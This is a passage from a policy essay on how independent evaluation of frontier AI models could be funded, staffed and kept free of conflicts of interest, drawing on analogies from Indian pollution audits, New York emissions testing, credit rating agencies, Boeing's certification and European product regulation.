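
The reserve could pay for repeat checks like those the colleges made in Gujarat. Neither the companies that paid into the fund nor the original evaluator could veto these checks.

Evaluators would compete for an assignment by submitting a test plan. A committee with fixed terms would first reject any plan that was technically inadequate or insecure, then compare the prices of the rest. This order matters because Gujarat's auditors competed on price until a typical fee no longer covered the cost of the work. If several evaluators qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them. The developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

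The administrator would pay in stages, such as when the evaluator finished collecting data and when it delivered its report. Kalkar and colleagues would ban extra pay for favourable results and for finding more faults. Both bans are sensible, since an evaluator that earned more for each fault would have a reason to exaggerate. But auditors in Gujarat earned extra for accuracy, whichever way the result went. An AI fund could add a similar bonus for tests with known answers, such as tests of models with planted abilities.

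The cost looks manageable. In the earlier illustration, 120 testers could examine 15 models a year for five threats, and another 24 could repeat a fifth of that work. If each tester cost $400,000 a year, including computing power, the pool would need $57.6 million a year, or about $11.5 million from each of five developers. The total is roughly a seventh of what Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest in evaluation each year.

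A more serious objection is that a committee that ran a full competition for every new model could delay releases or finish too late to affect them. The committee could avoid this by assigning evaluators to a developer for two or three years and holding competitions only when those terms ended.

Companies could also pool money for assessments without waiting for Congress. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This would help with the antitrust concerns that can arise when competitors combine their money. Assessors would need a record of red-teaming and strong internal security. A private pool could start sooner than a compulsory one, but, much like the federation's clearinghouse, it would depend on companies continuing to pay.

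### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Kalkar and colleagues describe these evaluators as having "employee-like" privileges, with access to models before release. According to Formosa Deportiva, the pledges left open who would fund the evaluators, how much they could see, and who they would report to.

Embedded evaluators can talk to engineers, follow a model as it changes, and notice problems that nobody would mention in a formal report. They should therefore find more faults than a team that gets a week with the finished model. But if the developer can cancel the arrangement, embedded evaluators may also have more to lose by reporting candidly, because their way of working depends on that access.

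Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also begin to see its problems as the staff do. Some psychologists have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are mildly encouraging, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant and didn't share an office with the managers.

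Employees also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. Formosa Deportiva reported that OpenAI fired three employees soon after making its pledge. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If they are, embedded evaluators may learn less than their access suggests. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators would protect both the company's secrets and its employees.

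Kalkar and colleagues reported in November that tensions over publishing findings already threatened the independence of the new arrangements. They also found Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" too vague. If a developer can block a report, the evaluator gains little by being critical, and outsiders are less likely to notice when an evaluation was too lenient. Developers need time to remove trade secrets and details that would help attackers. A contract could give them 30 days to do so, have an outside arbitrator settle disagreements, and let the evaluator say publicly that something is missing.

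Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, offers a way to protect embedded evaluators from dismissal. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years. A company owned by the trust holds the members' contracts, and it can't end one unless separate trustees agree. The board still relies on Meta to refill the trust, so the protection weakens as the money runs down. An AI developer could limit that problem by topping up its own trust every year to keep several years' funding in it.

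California may go beyond voluntary pledges and require embedded evaluators at companies developing the most powerful systems. Governor Gavin Newsom has asked a group of experts to recommend in November 2026 whether it should, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The group will also advise on standards for an adequate audit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind the state's new auditor laws, has warned that evaluators' contracts with the companies they examine can create a conflict of interest. A law requiring embedded evaluators would leave that conflict in place unless it also stopped developers from choosing and dismissing the evaluators.

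### Anthropic and Accenture

Accenture's position is harder because it does much more for Anthropic than evaluate models. In December 2025, nine months before the evaluation deal, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group to help other companies use Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model.

Accenture could therefore lose more than an evaluation fee. Suppose, for illustration, that its business built on Claude is worth $500 million, and that a harsh report adds two percentage points to the chance of losing it. The expected loss is $10 million, more than three times the $3 million in the earlier example. Anthropic's rule that evaluators hold no equity in it doesn't address this, because Accenture can profit from Claude without owning shares.

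Accenture also has a large reputation to protect and many clients who would want to know about a dangerous model. A scandal would harm it far more than it would harm a small non-profit. But reputation alone isn't a reliable safeguard. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, had a great deal to lose and still approved Enron's accounts while selling Enron consulting services.

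The arrangement is too new to judge by its results. Anthropic could make it more credible by giving an evaluator with no business built on Claude the right to repeat a random sample of Accenture's tests. It could also publish how much Accenture earns from evaluation and from the rest of the partnership.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Internal teams are to address the risks they identify, and an independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the response.

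Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another could hire the firm that designed its safety controls, and both could claim to have kept the promise. A company could also exclude its greatest risks from the audit, and customers might then read a narrow favourable report as approval of the whole system.

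Avani Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications could bring her company business and keep out some competitors. Her criticism of the accord is still sound. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts, and independent checks on audit quality. These checks would raise the chance of catching a lenient auditor, but developers could still choose and pay firms like hers. Gujarat's old system also had qualified auditors, common procedures, and the threat of decertification.

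The accord's signatories could address this without a new law. They could agree on a list of qualified evaluators, let an independent non-profit assign one to each company for a fixed term, and pay the non-profit to have a second evaluator repeat some of the work. A company confident in its safety controls would give up little by agreeing.

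## How the number of evaluators and developers changes the arrangement

The best division of work depends partly on how many developers need examining and how many evaluators can do it. A neutral body needs several evaluators before it can assign them to developers, and one public institute can test every frontier model only if there are few models.

### How concentrated the developers are

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index. They square each company's percentage share and add the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred companies scores 100.

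In 2024 Stein and colleagues assumed that advanced AI had six developers, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each:

(2 × 25²) + (4 × 12.5²) = 1,250 + 625 = 1,875

About 5.3 companies of equal size would produce the same concentration score as the AI industry. The AI score is higher than any of the census figures Stein and colleagues collected for older industries, including 1,500 for nuclear power, 1,030 for air transport and 191 for medical equipment. But they assumed the AI companies' market shares and did not measure them.

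The index also depends on sales, but a company with few customers can still build a dangerous model. If ten new developers each took 1% of the market and the original six shrank in proportion, the index would fall by less than a fifth, to about 1,529, while the number of developers to examine would rise from six to sixteen. The number of companies that train frontier models and the frequency of their releases are more useful for planning tests.

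### Bargaining over access

With five or six developers, officials can negotiate with each one. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five companies. Stein and colleagues think the small number of developers might let public bodies do much of the critical testing, even if those bodies work less efficiently than private firms.

Separate negotiations become impractical as the number of evaluators and developers grows. If each of eight evaluators makes its own agreement with each of five developers, they need 40 agreements. Twenty evaluators and twenty developers would need 400. If a public body wrote standard terms for everyone to sign, it would need 13 signatures in the first case and 40 in the second.

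Having few developers also gives each of them bargaining power. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant non-public access through individual contracts that outsiders rarely see, and that they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers have this influence whether they pay the evaluator or simply invite it in.

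Suppose an evaluator wants four weeks with a new model and the right to publish, while the developer prefers one week and a veto over publication. The outcome depends on what each side loses if the talks fail. The developer can invite another evaluator. The evaluator can approach other developers, but none of them can provide this model, so it will probably accept the one week.

The balance of power would reverse if the law banned untested releases and the state had licensed only one evaluator. The developer would lose sales with each week of delay, so the evaluator could insist on more time. The evaluator could also overcharge or work slowly, because the developer could not hire another evaluator.

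Governments can strengthen evaluators' position without creating a monopoly. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate access on evaluators' behalf, which would also let officials see the contract terms. They worry that evaluators who are unsure about their legal liability may accept exploitative contracts, and suggest that public institutes could temporarily take on some of that liability. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that developers can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

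### More developers and open-weight models

If there were 30 frontier developers instead of five, an evaluator that offended one would lose a thirtieth of its potential clients instead of a fifth, so it could be more candid. But a public institute would struggle to negotiate with all 30 or to test all their models in depth. It could instead give every model a short standard test and save its own staff for the most capable ones.

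Open-weight models change the bargaining more than a rise in the number of developers would. Once a company publishes its model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can test the model without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. The company can't shorten the test or block the report, and a second evaluator can repeat the work on exactly the same model.

The developer still controls access before release, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Outside evaluators may also know little about the training data or the company's own results. Users can modify a published model, so one release can lead to hundreds of versions. Evaluators can't test them all, so they would have to try the most worrying modifications on the original.

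### How many evaluators have non-public access

Outsiders can't make an exact count because many of the contracts are private. Public accounts clearly show three bodies testing frontier models with access that ordinary customers don't get: UK AISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre and METR.

Another five organisations have, or probably have, some non-public access: SecureBio, Faculty, Apollo Research, Transluce and Redwood Research. That makes about eight bodies, two of them public. FAR.AI's group could join them if the European Commission uses its legal powers to obtain a model for testing.

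The choice is narrower for any one test. For a test of biological risk, the clearest candidates among these eight are the two government institutes and SecureBio. SecureBio also works for governments, so a second opinion from a different institution may rely on some of the same experts.

### How many teams the work needs

A simple formula gives the average number of teams required:

teams = releases a year × tests per release × weeks per test ÷ working weeks a year

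The table uses the earlier illustration, in which each release needs tests for five threats, a team of 12 spends six weeks on each test, and a team works 45 weeks a year.

| Situation | Releases a year | Tests | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers, three releases each | 15 | 75 | 10 |
| The same, with a second team repeating a fifth of the tests | 15 | 90 | 12 |
| Five developers, six releases each | 30 | 150 | 20 |
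| Fifteen developers, three releases each | 45 | 225 | 30 |

The third row matches the pace Kalkar and colleagues report for leading developers, about one model every two months. Some releases would be minor updates that would not need a full set of tests.

If only eight teams were available in the first situation, they could finish 60 of the 75 tests, so a planner would have to drop one test in five or shorten them all. The eight known evaluators may have more or fewer than eight teams in total, because some employ far more people than others.

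Average demand also understates how many teams are needed in busy periods. If three developers planned releases for the same month and gave evaluators four weeks of access, the 15 tests would need about 23 teams at once. With one week of access, they would need 90, and adding people can't speed up some of the work. Longer access would therefore be a much cheaper way to relieve the shortage than hiring more evaluators.

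The largest uncertainty is how much work each test takes. Stein and colleagues estimated in early 2024 that if the risks proved high, expert red-teaming of one model would take 10 to 100 people for a month, and they gave the same range for three other kinds of in-depth testing. Together, the four would take 40 to 400 person-months per model, compared with about 80 in the illustration. The first row could therefore need from about five to nearly 50 teams.

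### One evaluator, a handful or many

| | One evaluator | A handful | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Limited by one budget | Can cover major releases if well funded | Can absorb a sudden rise in demand |
| Duplicated effort | Little | Some, which can serve as replication | A lot, unless they share tools |
| Common blind spots | Misses the same fault in every model | Fewer, if the teams use different methods | Fewer, unless they all copy the same test |
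| Bargaining power | Strong if the law requires its approval, otherwise weak | Stronger if they agree on common terms | Weak if developers choose among them |
| Effect of losing one | Testing stops | A large share of capacity disappears | Others can take over |

Thurnherr and colleagues worry that a public institute could become a "single point of failure" if its government cut its budget. They argue that a larger field with varied funding would survive such cuts, and that competition could improve the tests. An institute can also fail the public without losing money or staff. In 2026, the White House stopped CAISI from publishing, and outsiders had few other sources for the same information.

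A larger field can also find faults that one evaluator misses. In a hypothetical example, each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. In the table below, the second column assumes that the evaluators work independently, and the third assumes that half of that 30% comes from a weakness in a method they all use.

| Evaluators | All miss it, independent methods | All miss it, partly shared method | At least one misses it, independent methods |
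|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% | 51% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15% | 83% |

When evaluators all use the same method, a third evaluator adds little and a fifth adds almost nothing. A government would do better to fund a second method than a fourth team using the same one.

The last column matters if a developer can commission several reports and publish the one it prefers. With five evaluators, the developer would have an 83% chance of getting at least one report that missed the ability, even if all five evaluators worked honestly. If it had to publish all five reports, they would almost certainly reveal the ability. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest requiring developers to register certain internal safety evaluations in advance. Extending that requirement to outside tests would make it harder to hide an unwelcome result.

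### What happened when garages competed

Competition can also make individual evaluators less honest. New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private businesses, mostly repair shops, to do the testing. A garage that fails a car may lose a customer who would have paid for years of repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

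One study of 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010 counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles. Each extra rival raised the chance that a car passed by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for mileage, model, age and neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra rival led a facility to pass about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a facility had five or six rivals.

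Several comparisons suggest that the garages were lenient, not just testing cleaner cars. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. Among garages open to the public, those in their first year reacted more strongly to competition than established ones, perhaps because they needed to win customers.

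The most useful comparison for regulators is between cars tested under looser and stricter rules. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes before the test, but this also resets some of the sensors that the test checks. The state accepted two unready sensors in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, which made cheating harder with the newer cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars but had almost no effect on pass rates for the newer ones. This suggests that a stricter procedure can protect standards even when customers choose among many testers, though older cars differ in other ways too, so the rule may not explain the whole gap.

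New York's garages are an imperfect model for AI evaluators. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete by charging less and had more reason to compete on leniency. AI evaluators can compete on price, and many of them care about the result. But they are worse off in one respect, because an AI evaluator may have only three customers, while a garage has thousands. The evidence from the garages is also observational, since Bennett and colleagues used existing differences in competition and did not assign rivals at random.

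### What happened when a third rating agency grew

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The company being examined usually pays, as with most AI audits. For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the American market. Then Fitch, a smaller agency, went from issuing less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

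Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used data from 1995 to 2006 to compare changes in the two older agencies' ratings across industries where Fitch grew at different rates. A typical difference in Fitch's share, about 14 percentage points, was associated with a one-grade rise for about one company in five. With tighter controls for each company's finances, the estimate fell to one in nine and the evidence was weaker.

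The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P considered risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safe. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the value of a good reputation. A rating agency that expects large future profits has a strong reason to protect its reputation. A new rival takes some of those profits, so the agency has less to lose from a generous rating today. Companies couldn't avoid the stricter agencies, because Moody's and S&P rated almost all public corporate bonds whether or not the company paid.

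Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were already changing in ways that affected ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested and rejected several such explanations, but they could not run an experiment. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) later re-examined whether Fitch's growth led agencies to inflate ratings or whether concern for their reputations prevented it. Becker and Milbourn's 2011 study also covers only corporate bonds, so it can't explain the failed ratings of mortgage securities in the 2008 crisis.

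Competition has had mixed effects in related markets. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another rival, DBRS, did. Stronger regulatory pressure reduced the tendency to inflate ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that rating quality improved when a second agency entered a market with only one. They also cite evidence that competition improved the forecasts of stock analysts, who are paid by investors and whose mistakes become obvious much sooner than those of rating agencies.

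Frontier AI evaluation resembles corporate bond rating more than stock analysis, because the company being evaluated often pays the evaluator and a missed danger may stay hidden for years. The insurance study still gives a reason to prefer two evaluators to one, but it doesn't show that developers should be able to choose among ten.

### The four accounting firms

In accounting, only a few auditors are large enough for the biggest clients. Four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audit most large listed companies. There were five until Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal.

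The Herfindahl index that Stein and colleagues give for American accounting is only 138, but it covers the whole industry, including small bookkeepers and tax preparers. If four equal firms did all the audits of large companies, the index for that part of the market would be 2,500. A low index for AI assurance could hide concentration in the same way, since hundreds of firms may offer "AI assurance" while only three can test a model for biological risks.

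A large company can have even fewer auditors to choose from. If it wants to replace its auditor and one of the other three firms advises it on work that an auditor can't do, it has two candidates left unless it cancels that work. The Anthropic and Accenture partnership could create a similar problem if large consulting firms become the main AI evaluators and also sell products built on the models.

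Having few auditors also makes punishment harder. A regulator that shut down one of four equal firms would remove a quarter of the market's capacity and leave its clients competing for the other three. KPMG kept its audit business after the scandal over the secret inspection lists, though this doesn't prove that regulators were afraid to lose another firm. An AI licensing body with three evaluators would have the same difficulty punishing one of them.

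### Rules that change the effect of numbers

When a neutral body assigns evaluators, a larger field gives that body more candidates who have the right skills and no conflict of interest, and no longer gives developers more chances to find a lenient evaluator. With only two qualified teams, assignment changes little, because the developer can guess which team will be assigned and each team knows it will soon evaluate the same developer again.

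Compulsory rotation limits how much an evaluator can gain by pleasing one client. In the last year of a fixed term, the evaluator has no renewal to lose. But the developer can still choose a lenient successor, and the evaluator may want to be known among other developers as lenient. Gujarat's old system required rotation, and false reports were still common. In frontier AI, rotation would also waste the time each team had spent learning a developer's systems.

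Repeat checks help only if they are frequent and test the evaluator's result. New York carried out nearly 7,000 inspections of its emissions garages in 2010, some of them undercover. It then revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The garages performed about seven million tests a year, so there was roughly one inspection for every thousand tests. An AI regulator with 75 tests a year could match the Gujarat experiment's one-in-five rate by repeating 15 of them.

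A cap on licences, such as Connecticut's limit of five, makes each licence more valuable. If Becker and Milbourn's explanation applies here, evaluators would then have more reason to protect their reputations. But a cap can also leave too few teams for the work, shelter mediocre evaluators from better newcomers, and make officials reluctant to revoke a licence. A state could reduce these problems by setting the cap above the number of teams it expects to need and reopening some places every few years.

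A cap doesn't have to limit who can develop tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some of the necessary expertise use subcontractors or form consortia, so a small biology group could contribute to an official evaluation without its own licence. Universities and non-profits could also build new tests and try to repeat published results. They would have little reason to be lenient, because no developer would choose them to judge its model.

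## What to build first

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo outside audits, but experts haven't agreed on how to conduct one or what an auditor must know. Agreement could take a long time because evaluators learn mainly by testing real models, which they can rarely do until a developer or a government has a reason to let them. Governments have tried to solve this problem by testing models themselves and handing the work over later, by building a market for evaluations, or by setting a legal deadline and hoping that enough evaluators appear in time.

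### How the pieces depend on one another

Suppose a state wants outsiders to check how well every frontier model's safeguards block people seeking help with a pathogen. Researchers first need a method that measures how hard the safeguards are to defeat. A standards body can then write it down so that different evaluators test the same way. Training providers can teach the method, accreditors can check that a firm applies it properly, and lawmakers can make the evaluation compulsory. A regulator can then punish a developer whose model fails, if the result would survive a challenge in court.

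| Piece | What it relies on | What goes wrong if it comes too early |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement methods | Access to models, and experts on the risk | Some research leads nowhere |
| Standards | Methods with evidence behind them | Everyone repeats the same bad test |
| Trained evaluators | Methods to learn and real models to practise on | Certificates reveal little about skill |
| Accreditation | Standards, and inspectors who know the work | Weak firms gain an official endorsement |
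| Legal duties | Enough evaluators to do the work | Companies queue, or buy audits that nobody can rely on |
| Enforcement | Reliable results, and an authority with the power to act | The regulator loses in court |

An evaluator can be skilled at a method that doesn't work. Kalkar and colleagues stress this point and look to forensic science, where reviewers examine the evidence behind a method separately from the skill of the people who use it. In 2016, for example, the US president's council of science advisers found that bite-mark comparison lacked scientific validity, although trained examiners had used it in court for decades.

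A benchmark could have the same flaw. Two laboratories might give a model identical scores on 200 biology questions and both be wrong about whether it would help someone do an experiment. Kalkar and colleagues also cite US nuclear regulators, whose guidance covers comparing a reactor model's predictions with experimental data. An AI researcher could similarly check whether models with higher benchmark scores give people more help in an uplift study. Choosing what to measure is also hard, because the Center for Democracy and Technology finds little agreement on the key risks from AI or how they might arise.

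Kalkar and colleagues want an evaluator's licence to depend on its staff holding current certificates from an accredited body. Neither the criteria nor the institutions for this exist yet, so a state that required everything from the first day couldn't license anyone. This is one reason they would introduce licensing in stages. Inspectors' findings about past work would inform later licensing decisions, and the people writing standards would receive anonymous results from many evaluations.

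Some legal duties can also take effect before the science is settled. A law requiring developers to keep test records and give evaluators access doesn't need an agreed way to measure danger, because a regulator could enforce it by showing that a company had destroyed a file or locked an evaluator out. Requiring developers to pass a test depends on almost everything else in the table.

### Public testing first

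A government that starts by testing models itself can find out which methods work before it asks anyone else to use them. Stein and colleagues report that oversight developed this way in healthcare, life sciences, aviation, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants and defence contractors. Public bodies first learned through continued access to companies' information, then used this knowledge to write more standardised guidelines, and over time let private auditors take over some of the work.

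The pattern is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. Stein and colleagues describe it in one sentence and don't say how long each handover took or whether safety suffered. Healthcare and life sciences also overlap, since only one of their nine cases is medical. Two of the other examples, aviation and defence contractors, later ran into serious trouble.

The reason for starting with government is more convincing than the list. Private organisations that learn about a danger may keep it to themselves, and Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' climate research and Enron's auditors as examples. Companies shared more in telecommunications and power-grid cybersecurity, where common standards helped their own business. AI developers probably fall between these cases. They gain from a common file format for test results, but not from publicising a test that their own model fails. Stein and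 colleagues therefore want public bodies to have access to both private auditors' findings and developers' information.

Public testing alone can leave private evaluators too weak to take over. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that, for the next two to four years, governments bear some of the costs of entering the field by making quick grants for particular projects or assuming legal liability. Once the field is more active, officials could focus on supervising the main evaluators and rewarding good work.

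Thurnherr and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at two to four years, and the period could be tight. If a new evaluator spent a year negotiating access and another building and checking a test, it would enter its third year with one product. But a subsidy with no end date would give evaluators less reason to find customers. A government could promise two years of support, then extend it to four only for evaluators whose tests other teams had replicated.

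Officials can also tell evaluators what future customers will need. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that public bodies publish guidelines on which tests they want and state that these may become compulsory. Firms could then invest before a law takes effect. But Thurnherr and colleagues warn that overconfident guidelines could discourage experiments with other methods. Guidelines that name the risk but leave the method open would avoid much of this problem.

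### What Boeing's regulator could no longer check

A public body that outsources work can lose the staff who understand it. In the cases Stein and colleagues studied, regulators that did their own examinations of complicated products employed mostly technical specialists, while those that supervised private auditors could rely more on generalists. Generalists can check whether an auditor followed a procedure, but they may not notice when the procedure misses the main danger.

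American aviation shows how this can happen. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't examine every part of every aircraft, so it has long let manufacturers' employees approve some of the work on its behalf. In 2009, Boeing joined a system under which it chose and managed these employees itself. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

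The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail, but the FAA staff responsible for certification didn't know the full extent of the change. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

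A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities, including the FAA, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. A House committee's 2020 report cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure from the company. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work.

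Delegation had worked for decades while American flying became extremely safe, so the crashes don't show that regulators should do everything themselves. The FAA's mistake was to delegate without knowing enough to recognise which part it needed to examine itself. Boeing's employees also had a sharper conflict of interest than an independent evaluator would have, so the case is strongest as a warning against letting AI developers certify their own models. But an institute that relied on independent evaluators could become just as ignorant as the FAA.

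The solution is to keep testing. In the earlier illustration of 75 tests a year, an institute that repeated one test in five would need about two teams of 12. That would be one public tester for every five private ones, compared with one FAA official for about 33 of Boeing's delegates.

### Market building first in Britain

Britain tests frontier models through UK AISI, but for the rest of the economy it chose to develop a private market in AI assurance, which includes services such as bias audits and advice on managing risk. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in this market. The industry employed about 12,500 people and added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent firms made up a fairly small part of it, and customers had no clear way to judge their quality.

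Officials considered certifying the people who do the work, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting their firms. They chose to start with people. Firms offered such different services that general requirements would be hard to write, and too few standards existed for accreditation to achieve much.

Certifying evaluation processes had further drawbacks. Officials cited a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The survey found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed out because of the cost. A certified process might also be hard to update as methods improved, and a certificate could suggest that experts agreed on a method when they didn't.

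These are good reasons to delay accreditation, but some also count against certifying people. Examiners can't judge whether someone tests models well until they know what good testing involves. The government partly accepted this, saying it would be premature to set up a regulated professional body straight away. It planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills each job needs, and a list of the information evaluators need from companies. Professional certification would come later, perhaps starting with auditors, whose work is more mature.

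This preparation is cheap and easy to revise, and it addresses a gap. Research for the government with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms trained AI auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive or had little practical use. But qualified auditors still depend on whoever pays them, and a skills list doesn't give them access to a developer's model.

#### A slow first year

The AI Assurance Consortium, which is responsible for this work, began in June 2026, nine months after the government published its plan. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, lists the code of ethics and the skills framework as tasks for the consortium's first year, so they may not be ready until mid-2027.

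According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), work on the code, the skills framework and the information list was under way by September 2026, but the industry still had no agreed skills framework or professional body. A later techUK summary, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, describes delivery of the plan as well under way. Because techUK helps run the consortium, its optimism calls for some caution.

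The government also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to test highly capable systems. It planned to take the first applications in spring 2026, but techUK still described the fund as opening for applications in its notice for a late-September event.

Much of the money seems to have gone to a public laboratory. In January 2026, ministers announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) put the government's investment at £10.5 million, while ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* described the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If both figures refer to the same money, only about £500,000 remains for other recipients. An earlier government competition spent slightly more than that on four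 teams developing bias audits.

DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) lists the centre's tasks, which include researching how to measure AI performance and helping companies validate new assurance products. Officials set out to build a market and ended up paying for the measurement work that comes first. This is a sensible use of the money, even though it leaves little for private innovators, because measurement methods are a public good.

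Accreditation has moved furthest where a standard already exists. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers a company's procedures, so a customer can't use it to judge whether the company's model can help someone make a weapon.

The British approach also lets customers decide which services grow. techUK reports that investors, insurers and buyers increasingly ask for evidence about AI systems, which is encouraging for firms that test hospital software or bank chatbots. Few of those customers would pay for a study of pathogens. A market-first policy therefore works better for everyday AI than for catastrophic risks, for which Britain still relies largely on its public institute.

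### Legal duty first

The government acknowledged in its roadmap that investors have weak incentives to fund new assurance methods. A law can change that quickly by guaranteeing customers, but it can also create far more work than the approved assessors can handle.

#### Medical devices

The EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017, after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Private organisations called notified bodies check riskier devices before companies can sell them. The new Medical Device Regulation required every notified body to qualify again, and regulators did not approve the first one until January 2019.

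The regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. Certificates issued under the old rules would expire by May 2024. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications for new certificates, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990, according to the European Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadline. At that pace, the notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, while about 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of that year alone.

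In March 2023, with 36 notified bodies approved and hospitals at risk of losing devices they relied on, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. Manufacturers qualified only if they applied for a new certificate by May 2024. The original deadline did attract assessors, since the number of notified bodies later rose to about 50, but not soon enough.

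#### Defence contractors

The US Defense Department announced its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 because contractors often failed to protect sensitive information, even after promising to do so. The first version required an outside assessment of every contractor in the programme. In 2021 the department redesigned it and let many contractors assess themselves.

In its final programme rule of October 2024, the department estimated that 76,598 companies would still need an outside assessment. In late 2025, fewer than 100 organisations were authorised to carry one out. A certificate lasts three years, so once the scheme was fully running, these assessments would number about 25,500 a year. If 100 organisations shared the work, each would have to complete about one every working day.

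The department reduced the immediate pressure by phasing in the requirement. New contracts began including it in November 2025, mostly with self-assessment. The rule scheduled wider use of outside assessments for November 2026 and full operation for November 2028. This schedule gives assessors time to hire and train people, though contractors that wait for the last phase could still create a queue.

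#### High-risk AI in Europe

The EU's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies can check most of these systems themselves, but they need to know what counts as compliance. The European Commission asked European standards bodies to finish standards for this by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, delayed most of the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

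| Law | What ran short | How governments adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices | Approved assessors | Moved the May 2024 deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028 |
| US defence cybersecurity | Authorised assessors | Cut the number of outside assessments and spread the rest over several years |
| EU high-risk AI | Standards | Delayed the duties by 16 months or a year |

Postponing a deadline late puts companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage and encourages the others to wait. It also hurts assessors, who may have hired staff for work that doesn't arrive. A government can avoid some of this by publishing the number of assessors and their waiting times every few months, and by deciding in advance how far it would move the deadline if there were too few assessors.

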